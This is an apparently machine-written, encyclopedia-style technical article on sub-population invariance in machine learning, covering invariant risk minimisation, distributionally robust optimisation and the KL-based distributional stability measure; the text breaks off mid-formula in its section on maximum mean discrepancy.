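# Sub-population invariance: requiring a predictor to be stable only across sub-populations above a minimum size

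## What is invariant prediction, and why relax it?

In machine learning, a predictive model satisfies sub-population invariance when the relation between the features it uses and the outcome it predicts stays nearly the same in every sufficiently large part of the training data. This condition relaxes an older one, which requires the relation to be exactly the same in every setting the data could come from. Both belong to research on out-of-distribution generalisation, the problem of predicting well on data that differ from the training data.

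Most supervised learning uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Loss measures how wrong a prediction is. A low average training loss is good evidence about performance on new data only if the old and new examples are independent draws from one distribution. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) write in their survey *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* that real applications hardly ever satisfy this assumption, and that the performance of classical methods drops sharply when it fails.

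The data distribution can change between training and deployment in two ways. Let X be the inputs and Y the outcome. Their joint distribution factors into the distribution of X and the prediction rule, which is the distribution of Y given X. Under covariate shift, only the distribution of X changes, so inputs that were rare in training may become common, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Under a Y|X-shift, the rule changes, and more data from the old distribution won't correct a model that has fitted the old rule.

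Researchers studying invariance try to anticipate such changes by looking at how the training data already vary across environments. An environment is a source or condition of data collection, such as a country, a hospital or a year, with its own joint distribution of X and Y. If the relation between a feature and Y differs across training environments, it will probably differ again in a new one. A feature is spurious if it predicts Y in the training data through a relation that changes in other environments.

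### A running example

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built Colored MNIST, an artificial task in which the spurious feature is known in advance. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They gave digits 0 to 4 one preliminary label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so the digit's shape, S, agrees with the final label, Y, only 75% of the time. They then gave each image a colour, V, red or green, that depends on the final label. Colour is the spurious feature, because how closely it follows the label varies between environments, and the relation reverses in the test environment.

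| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape S agrees with Y | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour V agrees with Y | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Probability that Y = 1 when shape and colour both indicate 1 | 92% | 96% | 25% |

The last row follows from the other two by Bayes' rule. It shows a Y|X-shift, because the chance that the label is 1 falls from above 90% to 25% for the same kind of image. Given the shape alone, that chance stays at 75%.

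ERM favours colour over shape because colour is the better predictor in the pooled training data, where it matches the label 85% of the time. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained a neural network with ERM, it reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but 17.1% in the test environment, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. A network given only greyscale images reached about 73% in both.

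### Two forms of strict invariance

A model's representation, Φ, is the set of features it computes from X and uses to make its prediction. In Colored MNIST, Φ could be shape, colour or both. Strict invariance is a property of a representation and has two versions in the literature.

In the version based on means, E[Y | Φ(X) = z] is the same in all environments for every feature value z that they share. Arjovsky and colleagues use this version, and *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) adopts their definition. The version based on distributions is stricter, requiring the whole distribution of Y given Φ(X), including its spread, to be the same in all environments. This version appears in Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, and in the statistical work on causal inference from which the idea came.

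An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how invariance of means differs from invariance of distributions. In it, Y equals a cause X₁ plus random noise, whose variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The mean of Y given X₁ is X₁ in both environments, so X₁ is invariant in mean. But Y varies more around that mean in the second environment, so X₁ is not invariant in distribution. The two definitions agree when the outcome has only two values, as in Colored MNIST, because the mean then determines the whole distribution. Under both definitions, shape is invariant in Colored MNIST, but colour is not, and neither is the combination of shape and colour.

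Under certain assumptions, predicting from an invariant representation minimizes the worst-case error across environments. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives a causal argument for this. Suppose that new environments may change the inputs in any way but never act on Y directly or alter the mechanism that produces it. Then, in a linear model, the predictor with the smallest worst-case error over all those environments uses the direct causes of Y with their causal coefficients. Koyama and Yamaguchi reach a similar conclusion without a causal graph. An invariant feature gives the best worst-case predictor if every environment has a modified counterpart in which the rest of the input adds no information about Y. They give the example of a photograph of a dog on grass. The same picture can be taken in a studio with the same light and wind but an empty background, where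 only the dog's appearance helps predict the label.

### From causal prediction to invariant risk minimisation

Economists had known since the 1940s that the distribution of an outcome given its direct causes does not change under interventions on other variables. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses this invariance to infer causes. Its method, invariant causal prediction, takes every subset of the input variables and tests whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all observed environments, for example by comparing regression coefficients and the spread of the residuals. It then returns the variables that belong to every subset the test did not reject. With tests at the 5% level, the returned set contains only direct causes with probability at least 95%, provided no environment acts on Y itself. However, the method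 is cautious and can miss causes. Given the two variables S and V of Colored MNIST, it would correctly accept shape and reject colour. But when the two digit classes are equally common in all environments, the label is too, so the empty subset also passes and the method returns no variables.

It also needs input variables that mean something one by one. No single pixel is a cause of a label, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed to learn the representation instead of selecting variables, and called the approach invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Write Rₑ(f) for the expected loss of a predictor f in environment e, and split the predictor into a representation Φ and a final classifier w that acts on it. The IRM problem is then:

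minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w.

For the squared loss and the cross-entropy loss, the best classifier in an environment returns the conditional mean of Y given Φ(X). One classifier can be the best in all environments only if these means agree, so the constraint amounts to strict invariance of the conditional mean across the training environments. The sum in front of the constraint rules out useless solutions, such as a representation that discards everything, which may satisfy the constraint but predicts badly.

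Solving this exactly is hard, since checking a single candidate Φ already takes a separate minimisation in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues simplified the problem until ordinary gradient descent could handle it. They replaced the constraint by a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, and they allowed only linear classifiers w. An obvious penalty would be the distance between w and the best linear classifier of each environment, but in a small test case that distance jumped at exactly the representation they wanted to find. They measured instead how steeply the loss changes as w moves, which is zero when w is optimal. Finally, since any rescaling of w can be absorbed into Φ, they fixed w at the number 1. The result is IRMv1:

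minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) in w, taken at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

In the running example, the label, shape and colour are each coded as −1 or +1, and the loss is half the squared error. For a predictor that outputs a times the colour, the slope is a(a − 0.6) in the first environment and a(a − 0.8) in the second, so both slopes are zero only when a = 0. For a predictor that outputs a times the shape, the slope is a(a − 0.5) in both environments, so the penalty is zero at a = 0.5.

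In the image experiment, IRMv1 reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% in the test environment. No invariant model could exceed 75%. The test accuracy was a large improvement on 17.1%, but the comparison was biased in IRM's favor. As Kamath, Tangella and colleagues pointed out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, which nobody could do in practice.

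The same paper showed that IRMv1 can miss an invariance as simple as this one. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, shape and colour, and changed how often each agrees with the label. Shape now agrees 90% of the time, and colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, so shape is both the invariant feature and the stronger one. Yet with unlimited data and a very large λ, the linear version of IRM chooses a predictor that relies on colour more than ERM does. When colour reverses at test, so that it agrees with the label only 10% of the time, this predictor's loss is 0.38, against 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the predictor that uses shape alone. This happens because the linear version considers only linear classifiers. Its penalty imposes a single equation per environment, in which errors on some inputs can offset errors on others, whereas equal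 conditional means have to hold at each feature value separately. Adding more training environments of the same kind does not help. In actual neural networks the effect was milder, and IRMv1 and ERM performed about equally well on the test data. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) had already argued from a more general model that the IRM objective can often be expected to do no better than ERM.

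### Reasons to relax the requirement

Those faults belong to a particular algorithm, and a better penalty might fix them. *Enhancing Distributional Stability among Sub-populations* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), from a group centred on Tsinghua University, makes a three-part case for relaxing the goal of strict invariance itself.

Strict invariance requires a relation to hold in all possible environments, and nobody has data from all of them. Bühlmann gives the example of using data from ten countries to predict in every other country. An analyst can check that a relation holds in the ten, but not whether, or by how much, it breaks in an eleventh. Liu and colleagues regard this as a serious risk in high-stakes uses. Defenders of IRM can partly answer this with a proof by Arjovsky and colleagues that, in a linear setting, invariance across enough sufficiently diverse training environments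 carries over to all the others. Kamath and colleagues showed that two environments almost always suffice if inputs and outcomes take finitely many values and the distributions vary analytically (a very strong form of smoothness) with some underlying parameter. But they also constructed a family that varies continuously but not analytically, in which even infinitely many training environments do not reveal what happens in the rest. Generalizing from observed to possible environments therefore always rests on an assumption that the training data cannot confirm. It is also unclear which environments should count as possible. In Koyama and Yamaguchi's animal photographs, the appearance of the animal is invariant only if no environment is completely dark.

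The second difficulty is a practical one. The methods described so far need to know which environment each data point came from, and modern datasets often pool many sources without recording this. Liu and colleagues call this situation latent heterogeneity. MNIST, for example, contains digits from different writers under different conditions, and its makers deliberately shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures. Pooling the two training environments of Colored MNIST in the same way gives one distribution in which colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. With only one environment, there is nothing to compare, so the ERM solution satisfies the IRM constraint, and invariant causal prediction returns the empty set. Some researchers have tried to infer the missing environment labels from the data, but Liu and colleagues object that nobody can say what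 properties the inferred environments have, or whether the inference preserves the desired invariance.

Exact invariance may also not exist in real applications. Liu and colleagues doubt that it does, because noise levels are likely to differ between sources. Such differences violate the distribution form of strict invariance, as the example with variances 10 and 20 shows. They need not violate the mean form, and Arjovsky and colleagues explicitly allow the noise variance to change. For yes-or-no outcomes, however, changing the noise level changes the mean too. If one source mislabels 25% of its images and another 20%, the mean of Y given shape moves from 0.5 to 0.6 on the −1/+1 scale, so shape is not invariant under either definition.

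Kamath and colleagues showed by calculation that very small changes can destroy exact invariance. They took three two-bit environments in which shape agreed with the label exactly 75% of the time, and in which IRM found the shape predictor. They then changed the agreement rates to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, with equally small changes for colour, to imitate the effect of finite sampling. With the constraint enforced exactly, the linear version of IRM now returned the predictor that always outputs zero. Shape was still as good a feature as before for any practical purpose, but exact invariance treats a tiny difference between environments the same way as a large one.

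Practitioners already soften the criterion. IRMv1 with a moderate λ penalises departures from invariance without forbidding them, and Arjovsky and colleagues expected it to return approximately invariant solutions when the data are approximately invariant. But this approach doesn't express the size of a departure in units that are meaningful outside the algorithm, and IRMv1 still requires labelled environments.

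### The relaxed notion and its two versions

Liu and colleagues propose measuring variation within the training data instead of across given environments. They treat the data as a mixture and consider every sub-population that makes up at least some chosen share of it, say a tenth. They compare the prediction rule in each sub-population with the rule in the data as a whole, and record the largest difference. A small value means that no large part of the data follows a very different rule. The value doesn't have to be zero, and the method needs no environment labels. In pooled Colored MNIST, the sub-populations include the two original environments, which each make up half the data, and colour predicts the label better in one than in the other. They also include a great many groups that correspond to no real source. The method still has to assume that the rule at test time will not change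 far out of proportion to the variation found in training.

The idea has appeared under two names. Liu, Wu and colleagues introduced it as "distributional invariance" in *Distributionally Invariant Learning*, a preprint of June 2022. The abstract describes it as invariance among sub-populations down to a prescribed scale, with some variation allowed, and announces two algorithms, DIL-MMD and DIL-KL. They are named after two measures of the distance between distributions, the maximum mean discrepancy and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A rewritten version, with a partly different list of authors, appeared at the statistics and machine-learning conference AISTATS in May 2024. It calls the property "distributional stability", which is a better name because the property can hold to different degrees. The 2024 paper defines stability by the KL divergence alone and replaces the two earlier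 algorithms with a new one, stable risk minimisation (SRM), which adds a penalty for instability to the average loss.

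## Which sub-populations count, and how does this differ from guarding against the worst loss?

The value of distributional stability depends on which parts of the training data count as sub-populations. Liu and colleagues count every distribution that could be a large enough ingredient of the training distribution. Let P be the training distribution of inputs and outcomes together, and let the analyst pick a minimum mass α₀ between 0 and 1/2. A distribution Q is then in the sub-population set if

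P = αQ + (1 − α)Q₁

for some share α of at least α₀ and some distribution Q₁ that accounts for the remainder. Each of the two training environments in the pooled Colored MNIST data has α = 1/2, so it belongs to the set for every permitted α₀. Q need not have sharp boundaries, and may take half of the cases of one kind and a tenth of the cases of another.

A simpler test for membership is whether the density of Q is at most 1/α₀ times that of P everywhere. Every sub-population in the set meets this bound, because αQ is a part of P and cannot exceed it anywhere, so the density of Q is at most 1/α times that of P, and α is at least α₀. Conversely, if Q meets the bound, subtracting α₀Q from P leaves nothing negative, and dividing what is left by 1 − α₀ gives a proper distribution for the remainder. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) use this equivalence in their proofs in *Distributionally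 Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*. With α₀ = 0.1, a sub-population can make any kind of case up to ten times as common as it is in training, but it cannot contain a kind of case that never occurs there. In Colored MNIST, colour contradicts the label in 15% of the pooled training images and in 90% of the test images, a factor of six, so the test environment is in the set when α₀ is at most 1/6.

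In a sample of n data points, each point has probability 1/n. A sub-population is then a list of n nonnegative weights that sum to 1, each at most 1/(α₀n).

Suppose a model has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 on ten data points. With α₀ = 0.2, no weight may exceed 1/(0.2 × 10) = 0.5, so a sub-population must include at least two points. Any two points with a weight of 0.5 each qualify, as does the full sample with a weight of 0.1 on every point. There are 1,013 sub-populations that weight their points equally, and infinitely many that weight them unequally. With α₀ = 0.25, the cap is 0.4. The most concentrated sub-populations then put 0.4 on each of two points and 0.2 on a third, which in effect includes half of the third point.

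Lowering α₀ can only add sub-populations, because a Q with a share of at least 0.25 also has a share of at least 0.2. The largest difference between a sub-population's rule and the overall rule therefore stays the same or grows, which Liu and colleagues call monotonicity. A rule can be less stable down to a minimum share of 0.05 than down to 0.2, but never more stable, so stability values are comparable only if they use the same α₀.

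### The worst loss over the set

Liu and colleagues took this set from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a family of training methods that minimise the worst expected loss over a specified set of distributions. For the sub-population set, that worst case is easy to find. The expected loss in a sub-population is a weighted average of the losses, and the way to make it as large as possible is to put the maximum weight on the point with the highest loss, then on the next highest, until the weights add up to 1. The result is the average loss of the worst α₀ share of the data. In finance, where the losses are those of a portfolio, this quantity is the conditional value at risk. For the ten points above, whose plain average loss is 0.40, it takes these values:

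| Minimum mass α₀ | Largest weight on one point | Fewest points in a sub-population | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

An equivalent formula avoids the search over sub-populations:

worst expected loss = the minimum over η of [ η + (1/α₀) × the average of (loss − η)₊ ].

η is a threshold, and (loss − η)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. The best threshold is the loss that separates the worst α₀ share from the rest. In the example with α₀ = 0.2, a threshold of 0.6 leaves excesses of 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.06 over the ten points. The worst-case loss is then 0.6 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.90, as in the table. If the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, minimising over the parameters and η together is an ordinary convex problem, and solving it finds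 the model with the lowest worst-case loss.

### Selecting sub-populations by their inputs only

Liu and colleagues allow selection on both X and Y, so whether a data point belongs to a sub-population may depend on its outcome as well as its inputs. Duchi and colleagues mostly work with selection on X only. Q is then a mixture component of the distribution of X alone, and every sub-population keeps the original conditional distribution of Y given X. The worst case is again a conditional value at risk, but of the expected loss at each input rather than the loss observed there.

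This difference matters when outcomes contain random noise. In a greyscale version of Colored MNIST, a predictor that recognises every digit correctly still errs on 25% of the images, because their labels were flipped at random. If sub-populations can be selected on both X and Y, with α₀ = 0.25, one of them consists of exactly those images, and the predictor is wrong on all of them. Selection based only on X cannot depend on which labels were flipped, so the error rate is 25% in every sub-population. Duchi and colleagues therefore consider DRO with selection on X and Y too pessimistic for many uses.

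They illustrate the problem with a regression in which 85% of the points have positive X and very noisy outcomes, while the other 15% have negative X and no noise. The model is a straight line through the origin, but the data are V-shaped, so no line fits both arms. Ordinary training fits the majority and has an average absolute error of 1 on the minority, compared with about 0.8 on the majority. When DRO selects on X and Y, its worst case consists mostly of majority points with unlucky noise, and training concentrates on those. When it selects on X only, the worst case consists of inputs where the line is wrong on average, and the resulting line accounts for both arms.

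The difference also appeared on real data. Duchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on COMPAS, a dataset of convicts, to predict who would re-offend. They split the test data into two groups by each of seven attributes, such as age or race, and recorded the higher of the two groups' error rates. With ordinary training, this rate was about 38% on most of the splits. One version of DRO with selection on X and Y raised it by 4 to 11 percentage points, whereas DRO with selection on X alone lowered it by about 1 to 3 points on six of the seven splits.

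This approach depends on the expected loss at each input, which is hard to estimate because most datasets contain only one outcome per input. Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss varies smoothly, and estimate it using neighbouring points. Their main theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the trained model's expected loss in every sub-population of mass at least α₀ stays below a benchmark plus an error term that shrinks as the sample size n grows. The benchmark is the best value that any model of the chosen type could reach on a somewhat stricter criterion, which gives extra weight to large losses. At best, the error term shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of input variables. With ten inputs, halving it takes 2¹¹, or about 2,000, times as much data. In simulations the method did much better than this rate suggests. With up to ten inputs, it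 needed only about 500 points to clearly outperform ordinary training and DRO with selection on X and Y.

Selection on X only also assumes that Y depends on X in the same way in every group. Duchi and colleagues consider this reasonable when human annotators produce the label from the input, but not in general. For example, recidivism data may record the type of crime but not income or place of residence. If these unrecorded variables differ between groups, the rate of re-offending for the same type of crime will differ too. Duchi and colleagues therefore add a parameter δ, the largest amount by which such variables may change the expected loss at a given input. The extended method is the same as selection on X only when δ = 0, and becomes selection on X and Y as δ grows without limit.

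If sub-populations differ only in the distribution of X, the rule for Y given X is the same in all of them by construction, and the measure of distributional stability is zero for any dataset. Liu and colleagues therefore need selection on both X and Y to detect a change in that rule. Their set then also includes sub-populations picked for their random noise, which affects what kinds of features the method can find. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, treat the two kinds of selection as cases of a more general one, in which the analyst names the attributes that may define a sub-population. Selection on X and Y is the most conservative case.

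### High loss without a changed rule

DRO and distributional stability can use the same set of sub-populations, but DRO is based on the one with the highest loss, while stability is based on the one whose prediction rule differs most from the rule in the data as a whole. A sub-population can have a high loss even if its rule is the same as the overall rule.

Suppose a model predicts the duration of a journey from its distance. At a given distance, durations have a standard deviation of 2 minutes for short journeys and 10 minutes for long ones. Even if the model predicts the correct average for every distance, its mean squared error is 4 on short journeys and 100 on long ones. A sub-population of long journeys therefore has a high loss, although the distribution of durations at each distance is the same as in the whole population. DRO would concentrate on the long journeys even though no model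 could do better on them and the divergence between the two rules is zero. Inputs that are hard for the model have the same effect. A classifier may do badly on blurred photographs even though blurring does not change the correct label.

The rule can also differ in sub-populations where the loss is low. In the second training environment of Colored MNIST, colour contradicts the label in 10% of the images, compared with 15% in the pooled data. A predictor that relies on colour therefore does better there than on average, so searching for high losses misses this environment despite its different rule. Guarding against the worst loss also does not favour shape over colour. The colour predictor's error rate is 20% in its worse training environment, while the shape predictor's is 25% in both. Over the full sub-population set, a predictor that errs on a share e of the data has a worst-case error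 rate equal to the smaller of e/α₀ and 100%. Colour, with e = 0.15, therefore always does at least as well as shape, with e = 0.25. These results do not show whether comparing rules would favour shape.

Researchers working on worst-case training have also noticed the problem with noisy groups. In *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) analyse linear regression with labelled groups. A model's expected squared error in a group has two parts. One depends on how far the model's coefficients are from the best ones for that group, and the other is noise that no linear model can remove. If one group is noisy enough, minimising the worst group's loss amounts to fitting that group and ignoring the others. Suppose the best slope is 1 in one group, with a noise variance of 1, and 3 in another, with a noise variance of 9, and the input has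 mean zero and variance 1 in both. The model with the lowest worst-group loss has slope 3. Its loss in the quieter group is 5, although 1 was possible. Mo and colleagues propose subtracting the lowest achievable loss from each group's loss before taking the maximum. The slope that minimises this new maximum is 2, which is equally far from the best slope for each group.

Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, conclude that plain DRO makes sense only if all the distributions in the set pose problems of comparable difficulty. Otherwise someone has to decide how much loss to tolerate in each, and they consider these tolerances hard to set and specific to the application. The same difficulty arose when *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested worst-case methods on groups of patients and found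 none that consistently improved on ordinary training. The best achievable performance differed between groups, which made it unclear what the worst case should mean. Stability does not need such tolerances because it does not compare levels of loss. For the same reason, a good stability value is no evidence that a model predicts well, since a representation that discards all information about the outcome may be very stable.

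Liu and colleagues also claim that stability extends to more test distributions than DRO does. A DRO guarantee bounds the loss only for distributions in the set. Enlarging the set covers more test distributions but weakens the bound. With α₀ = 1/6, the set for Colored MNIST includes the test environment, but the shape predictor's worst-case error rate over the set is then 100%, compared with its actual rate of 25% in that environment. A set of sub-populations also cannot include inputs that are absent from the training data, however small α₀ is. DRO may still help outside the set. Duchi and colleagues trained a model on the chemical properties of red wines and used it to predict the quality of white wines, which are not a sub-population of the reds. DRO with selection only on X had lower losses than ordinary training, but no theorem guarantees that result.

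According to Liu and colleagues, stability can support a guarantee for test distributions outside the set, because it measures how much the rule varies rather than how bad the loss gets. But this wider reach comes from assuming that the rule will not change disproportionately at test time, not from the stability measure itself.

### Choosing the minimum mass

The analyst has to choose α₀ before measuring stability. Liu and colleagues knew the share of the smaller source in their simulations and set α₀ close to it, at 0.1 for a true share of 0.09 in one experiment and at 0.15 for 0.17 in another. The first choice is slightly too large, but this matters little because a group's possible influence shrinks gradually as its share falls below α₀. When α₀ = 0.1, a group with a share of 0.09 cannot be a sub-population by itself, but it can make up 90% of one. A group with a share of 0.01 can make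 up only 10%, so even a large change in its rule has a small effect on the comparison.

When heterogeneity is latent, nobody knows the groups' true shares. Li and colleagues, who use the sub-population set to evaluate finished models, suggest several grounds for choosing the minimum share, α₀. An organisation may decide as a matter of principle that its model must work for any group that makes up 20% of the data. It may also use a known group as a guide. In a dataset on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, an analyst who cares about patients of every race aged 50 or over can set α₀ to 5%, the share of the smallest such group. The guarantee then covers all groups of that size, including ones nobody thought to define.

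If no particular minimum size seems justified, Li and colleagues propose that the analyst instead fix the highest acceptable loss and report the smallest α₀ at which the worst-case loss stays within that limit. For the ten data points above and a limit of 0.85, this α₀ is 0.24. A smaller α₀ is better because it means the model performs acceptably even in small groups. Stability values are also monotonic in α₀, so an analyst could do the same with a limit on the change in the rule.

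The amount of data also limits the choice of α₀. A sub-population can contain as few as α₀n points, which is 100 when n = 2,000 and α₀ = 0.05. In a classification task of that size, Liu and colleagues found that their method's test accuracy remained high for α₀ between 0.05 and 0.17 but dropped for smaller values, which they attribute to too few samples and stronger noise. An α₀ that is somewhat too large may do less harm. Duchi and colleagues trained a model with α₀ = 0.3 in a simulation where the minority's true share was 15%. Its worst-case loss stayed within 1.2 times that of a model fitted with knowledge of the two groups, even when they evaluated it on much smaller sub-populations.

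Recent work on subgroup fairness involves a similar choice. Subgroup fairness requires a model to treat people similarly across combinations of attributes such as sex, race and age, and the number of combinations quickly outgrows the data. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 1,994 American communities described by 18 yes-or-no attributes. Of the 262,144 possible combinations, 1,180 occurred, and only five of these each contained more than 1% of the communities. Kim and colleagues enforce fairness only for combinations above a minimum share γ of the sample, together with the larger groups that one or two attributes define. They justify the cut-off with a theorem showing that the amount by which measured unfairness can exceed true unfairness depends mainly on the size of the smallest group included, and only weakly on the number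 of groups. The theorem does not apply to distributional stability, because it covers a finite list of groups defined by recorded attributes, whereas distributional stability involves infinitely many sub-populations, which may depend on the outcomes.

Kim and colleagues choose γ by trying several values on validation data and keeping the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The selected values ranged from 0.001 to 0.3 across four datasets, so no single share suits every problem. Even with a very small γ, the method did not ensure fairness for the smallest groups, and they recommend a moderate value. Validation data are less helpful for choosing α₀, because data from the same mixture as the training set do not contain the new conditions that a stable predictor is meant to handle.

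A group's share of the data is only a rough guide to how much we can learn about the group, because 5% may mean a hundred people or a hundred thousand. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses the number of people instead. For each group size, it calculates how high the rate of unfavourable predictions must be before a statistical test can conclude that the model disadvantages the group. In a very small group, even an extreme rate may not be enough. By the usual approximation, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points in a group of 25 and about 5 points in a group of 400.

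*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds this uncertainty into training, with a penalty that depends on the strength of the evidence rather than on a fixed minimum size. Its measure of unfairness counts only the part of a gap that lies beyond the margin of error, so a small group with a very large gap can count even when a larger group with a slight gap may not. A group that scores zero may still be at a disadvantage that there is too little data to establish. Similarly, a low value of distributional stability provides little information about groups far smaller than α₀.

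## How is a change in the prediction rule measured?

To measure stability, Liu and colleagues compare the prediction rule in a sub-population Q with the rule in the whole training distribution P. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(Q/P) when the data come from Q. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. An outcome that is twice as likely under Q as under P contributes log 2, or about 0.69, and one that is half as likely contributes −0.69. The average is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

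### Distributional stability

For prediction rules, the log-ratio compares the probability of the outcome given the inputs, and the average runs over inputs and outcomes as they occur in Q. Distributional stability (DS) is the largest such average over all sub-populations of mass at least α₀:

DS(α₀) = the supremum, over every Q in the sub-population set, of E_Q[ log( Q(Y | X) / P(Y | X) ) ].

The supremum is the smallest number that no sub-population's value exceeds. Replacing X with Φ(X) gives the measure for a representation rather than for the raw inputs. The name can mislead, because a higher DS means a less stable rule.

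KL divergence is also the increase in average log loss when a forecaster predicts outcomes in Q using the whole population's rule instead of Q's own. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. DS therefore has a unit that makes sense outside any training algorithm, unlike the penalty in IRMv1. Subtracting the loss from using Q's own rule, which is the lowest achievable in Q, also removes the part of the loss due to noise. Mo and colleagues similarly subtract each group's lowest achievable loss.

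In Colored MNIST, the rule for predicting the label from colour diverges from the pooled rule by 0.009 nats in the training environment where colour and label agree 80% of the time, and by 0.011 nats in the one where they agree 90% of the time. In the test environment, where they agree 10% of the time, the divergence is 1.40 nats. The sub-population set contains other members besides the two training environments, so the DS of colour is at least 0.011 nats but may be much higher.

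DS is never negative, because the KL divergence never is, and it cannot decrease when a lower α₀ enlarges the set of sub-populations. Liu and colleagues also relate DS to the two forms of strict invariance. If the sub-population set is replaced with the set of all possible environments, DS is zero exactly when the distribution of Y given X is the same in every environment. Also replacing the KL divergence with the average squared difference between E_Q[Y | X] and E_P[Y | X] gives the version based on means.

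The earlier example with noise variances of 10 and 20 shows why both replacements matter. The mean of Y given X₁ is the same in both environments, so the squared difference is zero. But if the noise is Gaussian, the KL divergence of the noisier environment from the quieter one is 0.15 nats. It is 0.10 nats in the opposite direction because KL divergence is not symmetric.

When DS is computed over the sub-population set itself, it is zero only if the inputs fully determine the outcome. Otherwise, some sub-population contains more than the usual share of one outcome at the same inputs, so its rule differs from the overall rule. This happens even if every real environment follows the same rule, so strict invariance does not imply a DS of zero.

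### The highest possible value

DS can't exceed log(1/α₀). To see why, split the divergence between the joint distributions of X and Y into two parts, using the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q_X ‖ P_X) + E_Q[ log( Q(Y | X) / P(Y | X) ) ].

The first part measures the change in the inputs, and the second measures the change in the rule. Since the first part is never negative, the second is at most KL(Q ‖ P). The density of a sub-population is at most 1/α₀ times that of P at every point, so the log-ratio of the joint densities is at most log(1/α₀), and so is its average, KL(Q ‖ P). This bound is 2.30 nats for α₀ = 0.1 and 3.00 nats for α₀ = 0.05.

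When a sub-population's inputs also differ from those of the whole population, the change in its prediction rule is below the ceiling. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a condition that never leads to complications, and the other half have a condition that leads to them 50% of the time. The patients with complications are a quarter of the total, so they qualify as a sub-population when α₀ = 0.25. Their joint divergence from the whole is log 4, or 1.39 nats, which equals the ceiling. But half of this comes from the change in inputs, because they all have the riskier condition. The change in the rule accounts for the other 0.69 nats, which is the largest change in the rule for any qualifying sub-population.

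A constant input cannot account for any of the divergence. Suppose 10% of loans default and the representation discards everything about the borrower. A sub-population can then differ from the whole only in its default rate, which can be at most 10%/α₀ or 100%, whichever is lower.

| Minimum mass α₀ | Ceiling log(1/α₀), in nats | Highest possible default rate | DS, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 100% | 2.30 |
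| 0.2 | 1.61 | 50% | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 33% | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 25% | 0.11 |

At α₀ = 0.1, the defaults alone form a sub-population, and DS reaches the ceiling. At α₀ = 0.2, every sub-population that includes all the defaults must include at least as many repaid loans, and DS falls by more than three quarters. In the last row, the sub-population with no defaults is furthest from the whole. Its divergence is log(1/0.9), or 0.11, compared with 0.09 for the sub-population with a default rate of 25%.

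A DS at the ceiling does not prove that the data mix different sources, because the loans could all come from one lender with a constant default rate. DS also depends on how common each outcome is. If half of the loans defaulted, DS would be log 2, or 0.69, for every permitted α₀.

The ceiling does not apply to data from outside the sub-population set. If some inputs have an outcome at test time that was impossible for them in training, the divergence of the new rule from the old one is infinite.

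### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions without using their densities. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) used it to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. The MMD depends on a kernel, a function k(a, b) that scores the similarity of two points. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(a − b)²/(2σ²)), which equals 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as their distance grows relative to the width σ.

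The mean embedding of a distribution is the function that gives, for each point t, the average similarity between t and a random draw from the distribution. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between two mean embeddings in the space of functions that the kernel generates. It gets its name from an equivalent definition, as the largest difference between a function's means under the two distributions, among all functions in that space with norm at most 1. The limit on the norm in effect restricts these to smooth functions of moderate size.

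The squared MMD needs only average similarities. If a and a′ are independent draws from P, and b and b′ are independent draws from Q, then:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)].

In words, it is the average similarity within each distribution minus twice the average similarity between them. With m points from P and n from Q, the usual estimator replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

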